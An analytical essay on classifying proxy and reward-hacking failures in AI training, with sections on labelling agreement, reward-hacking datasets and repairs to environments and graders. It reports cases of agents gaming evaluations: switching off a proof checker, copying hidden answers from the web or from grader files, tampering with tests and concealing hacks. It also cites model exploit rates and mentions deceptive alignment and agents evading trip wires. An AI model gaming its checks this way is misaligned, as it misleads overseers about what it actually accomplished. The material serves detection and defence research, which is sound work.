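Enron is an example of environment access with adversarial failure, because the power company exploited its control over when its plants closed for maintenance. Removing that control would have closed the gap, although a different pricing formula might have too. Dharna and colleagues report a case between programs in PAIRED, a training method in which one program designs tasks for two others. The designer is rewarded when one of them, the antagonist, outscores the other, the protagonist, which the researchers want to train. Such tasks are meant to be hard for the protagonist but solvable.

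In a robotics version, the task designer could change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. It appeared to distinguish between the two robots, making the task easier for the antagonist and harder for the protagonist, and training failed. The researchers never fully worked out how it did this. The case belongs in the environment row because requiring the designer to set the forces in advance, identically for both robots, would have prevented it from treating them differently.

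So ten of the twelve cells have a documented case, though several of these come from small simulations.

### Why the extremal column looks crowded

Most of the recorded stories fall in the extremal column. Its reward design cell contains the boat, the motorway where cars stopped on the slip road, and an agent that Whidden trained to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. According to Dharna and colleagues, Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. This got it out of the starting room quickly, but once outdoors it stopped at animated water and flowers, because their random movements kept producing new screens.

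This failure is extremal because the relation between new screens and exploration broke down in a new kind of place. A trial in the starting room, where the reward helped, would have shown nothing wrong. The failure does resemble a regressional one, since the agent was selecting for noise. Dharna and colleagues list the case with problems of observation encoding, but Whidden fixed it by raising the threshold at which a screen counted as new, so under the sorting rule it belongs in the row for faults in the reward.

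The cell for environment access with extremal failure also has an example. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the game *Doom* inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs fizzle out, which cannot happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such an agent visits states so far from the network's training data that the network gets them wrong. They called the strategy "adversarial" because it fooled the network, not because a second agent had a goal of its own.

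These examples are weak evidence of how common each combination is, because a model that turns out slightly worse than its score surprises nobody and so goes unreported. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls regressional failure by far the most benign type and also the hardest to avoid. The cell with the hundred-answers example may therefore contain far more real failures than the cell with the boat example.

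*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* comes closer to giving a count. It uses Terminal-Wrench, a collection of runs in which AI agents solve or cheat on command-line tasks, and assigns four of the collection's eleven exploit categories to Goodhart types. The paper classifies "hollow implementation", where a program passes the checks without doing the work, as extremal. This category has 2,243 runs.

There are two problems with reading this as evidence about frequencies. First, the agents were instructed to hack, so the numbers show how agents cheat when asked to. Second, the label is doubtful. Among honestly written programs, those that pass the checks tend to be better, and the relation fails because the agent produces a pass by other means, which makes these runs causal under the column rule above. One decision about definitions could therefore move more than two thousand cases to another column.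 The paper proposes labeling every run with both its Goodhart type and the defect in the checking program that allowed the exploit. This would nearly fill the table from data, but it has not yet been done.

### Is environment access with regressional error impossible?

This is the most strained of the twelve cells. An environment failure means the system reached somewhere the designer assumed it could not. Such places are usually outside the range where the designer saw the proxy and goal correlate, so environment failures tend to fit the extremal column. If the system gains access to a control instead, the failure tends to fit the causal column.

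The evolved radio is the most promising documented candidate, but it may not fit. Evolution passed on and refined the antenna as part of the circuit's design, so the winning circuit was systematically good at picking up signals, even though a radio signal that happens to hold steady for two milliseconds sounds like luck. Dharna and colleagues put the case under environmental weaknesses, but that row is doubtful too, because shielding looked like the weakest of the possible repairs.

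A constructed case shows that the cell can be filled in principle. Suppose the designer again keeps whichever of fifty finished robots saw the least mess in a week. The designer assumes that the robots stay in the office, but one door doesn't latch. Sometimes a robot rolls by chance into a corridor that the night staff keep spotless, and its score improves. How often this happens is unrelated to how well the robot cleans.

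Suppose skill again has variance 4, ordinary luck has variance 1, and the door adds normally distributed luck with variance 3. If a robot scores 10 points above average, its expected skill is 10 × 4/8 = 5 points above average, compared with 10 × 4/5 = 8 if the door is shut. Nothing about the corridor is extreme and no robot is trying to reach it, so the error is regressional, and the repair is to fix the door.

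The case depends on the designer choosing among finished robots. If the designer instead trains them on the same score, the robots that strayed into the corridor are rewarded for it, and later versions will learn to head for the door. The case then moves to another column, because the behavior is now a strategy rather than luck. So the combination is possible but probably rare among systems that keep learning, and it is most likely to occur in a single round of selection.

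### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated hand that hovered between the camera and an object is the best documented case whose column is disputed. Its row is clear, since better depth cues solved the problem. But OpenAI described policies that "trick the evaluators", and tricking somebody normally requires an aim, which suggests the adversarial column.

Whether that is right depends on whether one credits the hand with a goal of its own. If it has one, and the goal is approval, then the researchers wanted a grasp, the hand wanted a good rating, and it exploited the way they awarded ratings. This would be a cobra effect. If the hand is only the means by which the researchers raised the rating, then there is one optimizer and no adversary. The column for the teacher who changes grades similarly depends on whether the teacher is the regulator or works for one.

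Whether the hand counts as adversarial also depends on the definition. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* calls a failure adversarial when "an optimizer actively exploits the gap". That would include the hand whether or not it had a goal, but also the boat, the aircraft brakes and nearly everything else in the table. Garrabrant's definition requires an agent with a different goal, which at least keeps the adversarial column distinct.

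Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the hand represented the evaluators or their camera. The agent began by acting at random, and training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp. Hovering in the right place is much easier than grasping, so a blind search would have found it too. The researchers could have gotten better evidence by moving the camera without any further training. If the hand had only learned a position, it would have returned to the old place and no longer fooled the evaluators. If it had moved into the new line of sight, there would have been some reason to think it had a goal concerning what people see. This would still not be conclusive, because a hand trained with many camera positions might learn to follow the camera as a routine.

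Without the adversarial label, the hand could still be causal or extremal, and the result of the test of picking out cases instead of producing them depends on which hands are used for comparison. Among 1,000 clips of clumsy hands, there might be one real grasp and ten clips in which the hand happens to line up with the object. Only one of the eleven convincing clips would be real, so picking out convincing clips would not remove the failure. Among 1,000 clips of skilled hands, there might be 500 real grasps and the same ten accidents, so 98 per cent of the convincing clips would be real. The failure is therefore extremal when judged against the clumsy hands of early training and causal when judged against skilled hands.

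Causal seems the better label for what the hand did. People trust what they see of a grasp because they mostly watch competent hands, but this hand blocked the view and so broke the link between how a grasp looks and whether it is real. Someone classifying the training run could reasonably write "extremal" instead, because the run searched through clumsy behaviour for whatever scored well.

### The Convergence Analysis typology

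The nearest published scheme with two dimensions is the typology that Mateusz wrote up in March 2025 for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, based on ideas by a colleague. It starts from a causal diagram in which an intervention affects a target, and the target affects a measure. Each variable's value is a function of the variables that point to it, plus a random component. Somebody who acts on such a diagram can be wrong about three aspects of it:

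- **Structure** is about which variables influence which. Drug developers aimed at the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- **Function** is about the form of an influence. People once believed that a little alcohol was healthier than none, partly because many of the non-drinkers in the data had a history of alcohol abuse.
- **Randomness** is about how the random components behave. Someone who assumes that the severity of accidents has a thin tail, when the tail is fat, will prepare too little for the worst ones.

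The other dimension is the reason for the error. In a learning failure, the belief was wrong from the start. In a transfer failure, it was right at first but out of date by the time of the intervention. In a non-interference failure, it was right until the intervention itself made it wrong.

This differs from a table of sources and mechanisms, because both dimensions describe a mistaken belief and neither names a part of the design. A camera, a reward formula and a simulator could all produce a structural error. An appendix nevertheless says where Garrabrant's four types belong:

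| Type | Place in the typology |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the target |
| Extremal | A special case of an error about function |
| Causal | An error about structure, such as an intervention that has no influence on the target |
| Adversarial | Conditions at the time of the intervention differ from those at the time of learning |

The first three entries describe what is wrong with the diagram, but the adversarial entry gives the reason it is wrong. That entry matches the description of a transfer failure, for which Mateusz gives the example of processes that "optimized against the agent", so it belongs to the second dimension. This independently supports the complaint that the adversarial type is a different sort of category from the rest. The adversarial type also isn't tied to any one aspect, since Mateusz warns, under randomness,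 that what looks like noise may be an opponent's choice.

The entry for regressional failure is a direct path from the intervention to the measure. This is odd, because Manheim and Garrabrant draw the same path for the causal failure in which somebody changes the grades. Mateusz's reason is that random components cannot depend on anything else in the diagram, whereas choosing an option also fixes its error. For example, a coach who picks a particular seven-footer also gets whatever is misleading about that player's height. This makes sense, but it treats choosing a player and putting a player in high heels as the same sort of act, which removes the distinction between selection and intervention that the original four types depend on.

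The typology also assumes that learning finishes before the intervention starts, and that people learn by watching rather than experimenting. Mateusz says this assumption is for simplicity. Reinforcement learning systems, however, act and learn at the same time, so it can be hard to tell whether a belief was wrong from the start or became wrong because of the system's own actions.

### Does every failure involve a mistaken belief?

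The typology depends on the strong premise that all Goodhart problems come from misunderstanding the causal relations between intervention, target and measure. Mateusz also allows for limits on computation, but treats them as much the same as ignorance. Manheim and Garrabrant, by contrast, write that causal failures require neither uncertainty nor an "incorrect understanding of the relationships".

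Manheim and Garrabrant are inconsistent about this. Later in the same paper, they attribute causal failures to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a lack of foresight. In his follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim writes that causal Goodhart "is always a mistake of understanding".

Their windmill example helps to sort this out. Suppose a correct wind map predicts 10 units of power from a windmill, but each windmill slows the wind, so that with n of them each produces 10 − n/2. The total is

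n × (10 − n/2),

which is highest at n = 10, with 50 units. A builder who knows only the map will expect 200 units from 20 windmills and get none. A builder who also knows about the slowing will stop at ten, and each windmill will then produce half of what the map predicts.

In the second builder's case, the relation between map and power has collapsed, although the builder understood everything and has nothing to regret. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as such a collapse, so for them it can happen without any mistake. Mateusz counts a failure only if the result falls short of expectations and the person, on learning this, sees that they should have acted differently. By that definition, only the first builder, who did lack a causal belief, fails, so both positions are right under their own definitions.

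The stricter definition excludes some regressional cases, although the typology is meant to cover that type. The designer who keeps the best of 100 answers may expect 5.6 points and get 4.5, but would still choose the same answer after learning about the noise, so this is not a failure under Mateusz's definition. Mateusz does note that a mistake about noise simply added to the target is "relatively mild" because it doesn't change which intervention is best.

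The premise is harder to apply when the designer and the optimizer are different. A robot that closes its eyes may understand exactly how its reward works, while the designer overlooked something. But in Ashton's experiment, the learner that pressed the button was wrong about the weather. A diagram with one believer does not distinguish these cases, even though the first calls for examining the designer's assumptions and the second for examining the learner's data.

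### Changing the columns or adding a dimension

An adversary works through the other mechanisms, so one could drop the adversarial column and record separately who is optimizing, much as Fronsdal's two lists do. The table would shrink to nine cells, and its three adversarial entries would all move to the causal column, because the executives and the power company produced the numbers that the measure responded to. The change would also narrow the dispute about the hand. One could enter the hand as causal without deciding whether it had a goal, since that question affects only the separate record.

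*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* supports the change, since it describes the gap as "a property of the proxy, not the optimizer's intent". The note should still be required, because *Goodhart Taxonomy* regards adversarial failure as the main mechanism behind the original Goodhart's law, and Krakovna and Kumar use the label for deceptive alignment, in which a trained system with its own objective only appears to share the designer's. It would be better for the note to record who was optimizing, and for what, because a plain yes or no would lose information. For example, Manheim's list of multi-agent failures includes accidental steering, in which several agents do harm together without any of them being hostile.

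Adding severity as a third dimension is less attractive. With four outcomes from none to strong, the twelve cells become 48, and most would be empty. Grading a failure also requires knowing how the average goal changes as selection gets stronger, and a story about one boat gives only one point on that curve. The grade can also change within a single system, since a reward model can improve a language model's answers under light optimization and make them worse under heavier optimization. The work that Majka and colleagues build on separates cases where optimizing a proxy helps the goal from cases where it does harm. That distinction is worth recording for a particular system at a stated level of optimization, but it doesn't divide failures into types.

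The remaining option is to let a failure have several labels. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together, and *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* reports moving a whole list of examples between regressional and extremal "without difficulty". But labels could then be applied so freely that every failure counts as regressional, and that label would no longer distinguish one failure from another.

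To avoid counting a case twice, a tally could divide it between the two columns according to how much of the loss each mechanism explains. The dog that pressed the barometer's button lost 1.3 points to the regressional mechanism and 2.1 to the causal one, so about two fifths of the case would go in the regressional column and three fifths in the causal column. Few failures are measured this well, and the shares can depend on the order in which one removes the mechanisms.

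## Can different people sort the same failure into the same cell?

A table of sources and mechanisms is only useful if people who read about the same failure usually put it in the same cell. If they don't, the number of failures in each cell mostly reflects who did the sorting. The grasping hand could go in more than one column, and the StarCraft agents that left their area of control could go in two rows. Nobody appears to have measured how common such cases are for the four mechanisms.

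### One example, four mechanisms

The blogger who moved a list of examples between regressional and extremal was applying the four types to the use of agreement as a proxy for being right. One example was power, since powerful people get more agreement whether or not they are right. The blogger first called this adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again, and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for extremal.

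The example was hard to classify partly because it was not described in enough detail to show which of several situations it meant. If subordinates flatter a boss to win favours, the failure is adversarial, because they have a goal of their own. If the boss starts acting more dominant and people give way without meaning to, it is causal. If the boss picks advisers by how often they agree, and some of them merely tend to defer, it is regressional.

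The remaining trouble came from the boundaries between types. The blogger thought that regressional and extremal errors differ only in degree. A reader proposed a sharper distinction, in which a signal fails regressionally if it stops working as soon as someone optimizes it, and extremally if it works until its values get very high. The reader's example of a regressional failure was an empty inbox, which usually shows that its owner has dealt with everything, but not if the owner has set up a filter that deletes all incoming mail. By Garrabrant's test, this failure is causal rather than regressional, because anyone who picked out people whose inboxes happened to be empty would still mostly find diligent ones.

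One blogger and one reader can't show how common such confusion is. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* proposed a larger test, sorting three existing lists of examples into the four types: the public collection of specification gaming in AI, Wikipedia's examples of perverse incentives, and the examples in a paper on trained systems that are themselves optimizers. Nobody seems to have published the result. Krakovna and Kumar came closest, but they matched whole classes of problem to mechanisms rather than sorting individual cases.

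A recent survey suggests that it would be hard to sort failures from short descriptions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and make them safe, treats the four types as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses" because each type requires evidence of its own mechanism. Several mechanisms could lead a model to game an evaluation, so people who know only that it did so have to guess the type, and they will guess differently.

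### What the annotated collections report

There is more evidence on labelling reward hacks, though not by the three sources of error used here. Five collections from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers label them.

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,632 hacks in 331 command-line environments found by screening 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, which contains 10,919 runs on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model tried to bypass or ignore the task's constraints without being prompted to. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had an AI model write realistic coding sessions, 268 with a hack and 249 without.

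*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three data-modelling tasks and recorded how often agents took them. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merged eleven earlier datasets, including the first three described here, into one with 92,761 entries.

| Collection | Kinds of hack | Who or what labelled them | Agreement on whether it is a hack | Agreement on the kind |
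|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 11, overlapping | An AI judge, with spot checks by people | None given | None given |
| METR | Several, overlapping | Staff and contractors, for 2,690 runs | None given | None given |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 54, overlapping | Three software engineers | κ = 0.78 | κ = 0.82 |
| Prasad and colleagues | 9, overlapping | Two AI judges, with a small check by people | κ = 0.87 | None given |
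| Quan and colleagues | 6 | A fixed rule applied to the earlier labels | None given | None given |

The symbol κ stands for Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In the hardest of Prasad and colleagues' tasks, the data contained no pattern to learn, so any real gain in the score had to come from fitting the public test answers. One AI judge found a hack in about 12 per cent of these runs and the other in 21 per cent, and they gave the same verdict in 86 per cent. But two judges who handed out verdicts at random, at those same rates, would agree in

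0.12 × 0.21 + 0.88 × 0.79 = 0.72

of the runs. Kappa is therefore only about (0.86 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.5. The judges differed mainly in how large a gain they were willing to put down to noise. On the two tasks with a more obvious shortcut, kappa was around 0.9.

The 0.82 for kinds of hack is the most encouraging figure in the table because it shows that people can agree on fine categories, but the conditions made agreement easy. The AI model had written each hack to illustrate a named type from the list the engineers used, and automatic checks had filtered the sessions before the engineers saw them. The engineers accepted about 81 per cent of the remaining sessions, and rejected more of the subjective types, such as tampering with how a program runs. Deshpande and colleagues also had AI models label each session three times. The models were perfectly consistent on solutions aimed at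 specific test cases, but only 57 per cent consistent on runtime manipulation.

Agreement is harder to define when one failure can have several types. About 39 per cent of Deshpande and colleagues' sessions have several types, and the eleven counts in Terminal Wrench add up to 6,447 labels for 3,632 hacks, or nearly 1.8 each. If one person ticks two types and another ticks only one of them, they have partly agreed, and the agreement score depends on how much credit a partial match gets.

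Quan and colleagues used a fixed order of priority to classify runs with more than one label. A METR run labelled both "sabotage" and "hardcoded solution" counts as sabotage, which they file under deception. With the opposite order, the same run would count as evaluation gaming. Applying the rule always gives the same category, but this doesn't show that two people would choose the same one on their own. Three of their six categories are also very similar. Modifying a test is evaluation gaming, patching the program that runs the tests is environment exploitation, and overwriting the function that grades the result is reward tampering.

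Most of these labels describe what the agent did, which doesn't always reveal the source of the error. "Binary hijacking", where an agent replaces a system program, clearly belongs under environment access. But a "hollow implementation", which passes the tests without doing the work, could result from a badly written test or from a requirement that is impractical to check. People could therefore agree well on the published labels and still disagree on the rows.

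Two labellers can also agree on most cases and still give different totals. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used AI judges to decide whether a model's written reasoning admitted a hack or concealed it. One judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with a human annotator on 87 per cent of 150 cases (kappa 0.70), which were randomly sampled from a set of 491 hacks. But the judge found concealment in 35 per cent of the full set, and the human found it in 24 per cent of the sample. Counts of failures in each cell could differ between labellers by as much.

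Two papers try to avoid human labelling, but their methods have limits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two known hacks, a hidden solution and readable tests, in ordinary tasks, so the kind of hack is known in advance. This works only for hacks that the designers thought of, and the most instructive proxy failures are the ones nobody foresaw. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* tries to derive categories from the data. A program grouped similar runs from Terminal Wrench and a language model named the groups, but the names reflected the wording of the naming prompt.

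### What software engineers learned

Software engineers faced the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to record what was wrong with a program separately from what had exposed the fault. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) described a scheme they had developed at IBM, which records what is wrong as the defect's type and the circumstances that exposed it as its trigger. The trigger is a little like optimization pressure, which exposes a gap that was already there.

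The programmer who fixes a defect picks one of eight types, and the fix usually makes the choice obvious. The type is "assignment" if the programmer changed a few lines that set a value, and "function" if the correction needed a formal design change. Chillarege and colleagues decided against asking programmers directly where in the process the defect was introduced, because programmers would have to speculate and the results would be "good opinion surveys" but not measurements. Analysts instead infer the stage from the type. For example, they trace function defects back to high-level design.

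This division of labour made the labels useful. In one IBM component with a troubled history, function defects rose to almost half of all defects in the last period before release, when their share should have been falling. The rise was a sign that the design needed another review, which more testing could not have replaced. The team also treated the categories as open to revision, and went from five types to eight as it tried the scheme on larger projects.

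The sorting rule for the three sources also uses the repair to decide the row. But Chillarege and colleagues relied on a repair that somebody had just made, whereas many AI failures have no recorded repair. The labeller then has to imagine one, which brings back some of the guesswork they wanted to remove. They also based their case for their scheme's reliability mainly on its design, which has few and distinct classes, and later researchers questioned whether different people give the same defect the same type.

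*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) classifies flaws by how they got into a system, when they did so, and where in the system they were. The first dimension, called genesis, includes whether anybody introduced the flaw on purpose. This is often the hardest thing to determine from the program alone, because a deliberate back door can look just like a careless mistake. Labellers have the same difficulty with the adversarial column, because they have to know what the agent was after.

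Bishop and Bailey (1996), in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, judged security taxonomies by the standard of biology, where two animals of the same species always end up in the same groups. They argued that security taxonomies fail this standard because one flaw can fall into several classes, depending on the level at which someone describes it. Suppose a program copies a long input into a space that is too short, and the excess overwrites instructions that the computer then runs. A programmer can correctly call this a failure to check the input, and an operating system designer can also correctly call it a failure to keep data separate from instructions.

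People can also describe the same proxy failure at different levels. When an AI model rewrites the test that scores it, an engineer who maintains the computer will see a file that the model should not have been able to change, and would put the case under environment access. A researcher who designs the training may see a reward that should never have depended on that file, and might put the case under reward design.

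*Tree Approach to Vulnerability Classification* (Engle, Whalen and colleagues, 2006), which Bishop co-wrote, classifies a vulnerability by the conditions that must hold for it to exist, and allows it to belong to several classes. The overflow needs both an unchecked input and a computer that runs data as instructions, so an analyst records both. To apply this method to the table, an analyst would ask whether each of three changes would have closed the gap: a better view, a better reward or a blocked path. For the StarCraft agents, the answers are no, yes and yes. Two labellers can give the same three answers even if they would have disagreed about which row to choose.

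Clear instructions may not be enough to make people agree. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked people to judge what had become of proposed research questions in astronomy. Although the judges had step-by-step decision procedures and worked examples, they agreed on only 41 to 44 per cent of the labels, with a kappa of 0.17. The paper concludes that the categories were at fault. It recommends fewer labels, conditions a reader can check, and a minimum kappa between people before anyone uses the labels to grade an AI model. The rule for choosing a column is also a step-by-step procedure, so it could fail in the same way.

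### A test for the two-way table

A fair test needs cases that were not chosen because they fit the classification. A suitable sample would be 300 failures, 100 from each of three sources: published anecdotes of the kind Dharna and colleagues collected, METR's unprompted hacks, and Terminal Wrench, with no more than one hack per task. The cases should be drawn at random, excluding any already in the table. Results for the three groups should be reported separately because the Terminal Wrench agents were instructed to cheat.

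The number of cases matters because a small sample is too imprecise to separate poor agreement from acceptable agreement. Suppose two labellers agree on the column in 67.5 per cent of cases and would agree in 35 per cent by chance, so kappa is 0.5. With 150 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. With 300, it runs from 0.42 to 0.58, which rules out a true value of 0.6.

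Each case needs a one-page description, in neutral language, of the designer's goal, the proxy, what the system could see and do, who was optimizing and for what, and what happened to both the proxy and the goal. Where somebody fixed the problem, a random half of the descriptions should mention the fix. If labellers agree on the row only when they know the fix, the rule can classify failures only after they have been fixed, so it can't be used to diagnose them.

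Four people with experience of training or evaluating AI systems would then label all 300 cases without consulting one another. None of them should have helped to design the table, and they should first practise on 20 other cases. For each failure, they would answer the three questions about repairs to choose a main row, then apply the column rule to choose a main column. They could also answer "cannot tell", or add a second label, since Manheim and Garrabrant expect the mechanisms to occur together. At ten minutes a case, this would take each person about 50 hours.

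AI models could sort failures faster than people, but they are a poor substitute at this stage. Prasad and colleagues checked two AI judges against human labels on 25 mostly difficult cases, and each judge matched the human label in only 19, although the judges agreed well with each other overall. *Why2Speak* (2026), which had two people and a program sort remarks by type, says that an automatic labeller "cannot exceed the reliability of the scheme" it applies. The two people in that study reached a kappa of just 0.23, even excluding items that either had marked "none".

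With four labellers, the natural measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among any number of people with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Rows and columns need separate agreement rates, because people could agree on one and not the other. Agreement on the cell will be lower than on either, because both the row and the column must match. If two people agree on the row in 85 per cent of cases and on the column in 80 per cent, and the disagreements are unrelated, they will agree on the cell in only 68 per cent.

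Raw agreement should be reported alongside alpha in case most failures are of one type. If nine in ten are extremal, chance alone would produce 82 per cent agreement, and people who agree on 90 per cent of cases would get a kappa of only 0.44. *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021) reported very low kappa for two categories, although annotators agreed more than 90 per cent of the time. It used Gwet's AC1 instead, which is less sensitive to uneven category sizes.

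The pass mark has to be set before anyone sees the data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) did this for a scheme that also had two dimensions. Seven AI models sorted 186 claims from research papers by strength of method and strength of claim, and alpha had to exceed 0.6 on both. Alpha was 0.66 for method and 0.56 for claim, so only method passed. The same mark would suit the table. If the whole confidence interval for the rows or for the columns lies below 0.6, that classification is too unreliable for sorting or counting individual failures.

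People seem more likely to disagree about the column than the row, especially when choosing between extremal and causal. Hollow implementations, the largest category in Terminal Wrench, fall on the line between those two. If most disagreements involve one pair of columns, merging the pair might make the classification workable. But the merged version would need to be tested on a new sample, because a merger chosen to remove the observed disagreements will always look better on the cases that produced them.

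## What does knowing the source help to find and repair?

Someone who knows the source of an error knows which component to inspect and who can change it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs that show why this is useful. Both come from Terminal-Bench 3, a collection of tasks that AI agents solve by typing commands, and in both the agent earned full marks without doing the intended work. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem, and its submission contained a setting that switched off part of the proof checker. In the other, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged together, but it found the hidden answers online and copied them into the required format.

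Both tasks already ran the grader in a separate environment, so that precaution would not have helped. In the first case, whoever packaged the task has to keep the checker's settings out of the submission. In the second, an engineer has to block the download, or the grader needs a record of how the agent reached its answer. Zheng and colleagues add that banning the one setting would not fix the underlying problem. The designer has to decide what a submission is allowed to change.

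| Source of error | What to inspect | Who can change it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation limits | What the grader or rater gets to see | Whoever runs the measurements or instructs the raters | More measurements, with independent errors |
| Reward design | The formula, tests or reward model | The author of the tests or the team that trains the reward model | A revised or retrained reward |
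| Environment access | The files, network and controls within reach | The engineers who maintain the simulator or sandbox | Isolation, bug fixes and explicit constraints |

### What became of the 2016 remedies

Amodei and colleagues followed their list of causes with ten possible remedies, which they called preliminary. One was reward pretraining, for agents that can influence their own reward. The designer trains the reward function in advance and then freezes it so that the agent cannot alter it. But then the designer cannot improve it either. This was the case with the Atari agents mentioned earlier, whose predicted scores ended up high and real scores low.

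Another remedy was to combine several rewards, for example by taking the lowest, so that an agent has to exploit all of them, though some behaviours will still do so. A third was careful engineering, including testing, formal verification and a sandbox to separate the agent from its reward signal. Amodei and colleagues did not expect this to catch every bug. They also suggested trip wires, loopholes that the designer deliberately leaves open and monitors. A trip wire reveals a problem without repairing it, and a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

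Developers of coding agents now use versions of several of these remedies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software tasks for a language model from the company Reflection. The developers graded each submission in a separate environment and removed later versions of the code that could have exposed the solution. When a submission passed the tests, a second AI model checked it for signs of cheating, and any submission it classed as a hack got zero. In effect, the agent received the lower of two rewards.

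For command-line tasks, Reflection's developers gave an adversarial agent a list of known kinds of hack and told it to try to get full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. They discarded every task it hacked. When a training run revealed a new hack, they also removed the tasks that allowed it. The adversarial agent resembles another idea from 2016, a reward function that is itself an agent and looks for cases where the system earns reward that a person would not give.

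### Better measurements

An extra measurement helps with an observation limit only if it fails in different circumstances from the first. Suppose a designer averages k measurements of the same goal, each with an error of variance v, and any two errors have correlation r. The variance of the average's error is then

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

In the earlier example, the goal had variance 4 and the error had variance 1, so an option's expected advantage was 4/5 of what its score suggested. Averaging in a second measurement with an independent error halves the error variance and raises that fraction to about 0.89. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the fraction rises only to about 0.82, and it would stay below 0.84 even with a thousand such measurements.

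The same applies when the system can interfere with the measurement, so the cleaning robot's second camera should be on the ceiling rather than on the robot's head.

Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that detectors of cheating work better when they have more information about a run. Such detectors often read only the agent's transcript, which omits facts such as where the grader's inputs came from. BenchShield records these facts from the computers that run the evaluation. It was 96 per cent accurate at telling runs that used a loophole from runs where the loophole was available but unused, compared with 36 per cent for a detector that read only transcripts. The two detectors may differ in other ways, so the extra records may not explain the whole gap.

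### Corrected rewards

A designer who rewrites a reward can easily introduce a new error. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined tasks that reward an AI model when its bug fix passes the project's tests. Where the tests accepted a wrong fix, Rajan had a language model write additional tests to reject it. Of the 105 new tests with a clear result, 65 also rejected the project's own correct fix, so training on them would have penalized the right answer.

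A second model then judged whether the new tests blocked the wrong fixes. In a run without a check against the correct fix, it classified seven of eight faulty tasks as repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was. Rajan therefore keeps a new test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. With this rule, Rajan found a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training dataset.

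Reflection's developers also used AI judges to look for errors in both directions. One judge searched for tests that reject reasonable solutions because the instructions were ambiguous, and another tried to write incomplete solutions that would pass. The developers rewrote task descriptions where they could and excluded tasks they could not fix. They also reported recurring flaws to the companies that had sold them tasks, and those companies could correct the flaws at the source.

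### Closing off the environment

Many recent failures in coding tasks occur because designers left the answers accessible to the agent. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites the software company Cursor's audit of 731 runs. In 57 per cent of the reward hacks, the agent found the published fix on the web, and in another 9 per cent it recovered the fix from the project's stored history. Changing the tests would not solve this, because the copied fix is correct.

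The repair has to restrict what the agent can reach. *Arctic-SWE* warns against relying on settings that the agent can see and change, and blocks connections at the network level instead. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also isolates each task from the network. An agent searches for remaining hacks, the developers fix what it finds, and the agent runs again on the repaired environment.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much such repairs help. The benchmark has four task families: processing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which agents do separately or in chains. The grader recomputes the results on hidden data, and a separate set of rules checks the run's logs for exploits, so a run can produce correct results and still contain an exploit. The instructions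 do not mention cheating or monitoring.

Thaman tested 13 models, and newer ones have since overtaken them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o stayed below 1 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 3.9 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 4.6 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning models ranged from 6.8 per cent for o1 to 11.8 per cent for o3, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9 per cent.

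One o3 run shows how knowing the source of a failure can guide its repair. The agent had to extract certain entries from a large log, but it copied them from a nearby file that held the grader's answers. When Thaman removed that file from the agent's environment, the same agent did the extraction itself.

Thaman tried four repairs separately and together. The last column applies the sorting rule to them.

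| Environment | Average exploit rate | Source that the repair addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% | None |
| Fewer files within reach | 4.1% | Environment access |
| File names or codes that change with each task | 5.2% | Environment access, observation limits |
| Strict grading outside the agent's environment | 3.8% | Environment access, reward design |
| Checks that each step took place | 4.4% | Observation limits |
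| All four | 0.8% | All three |

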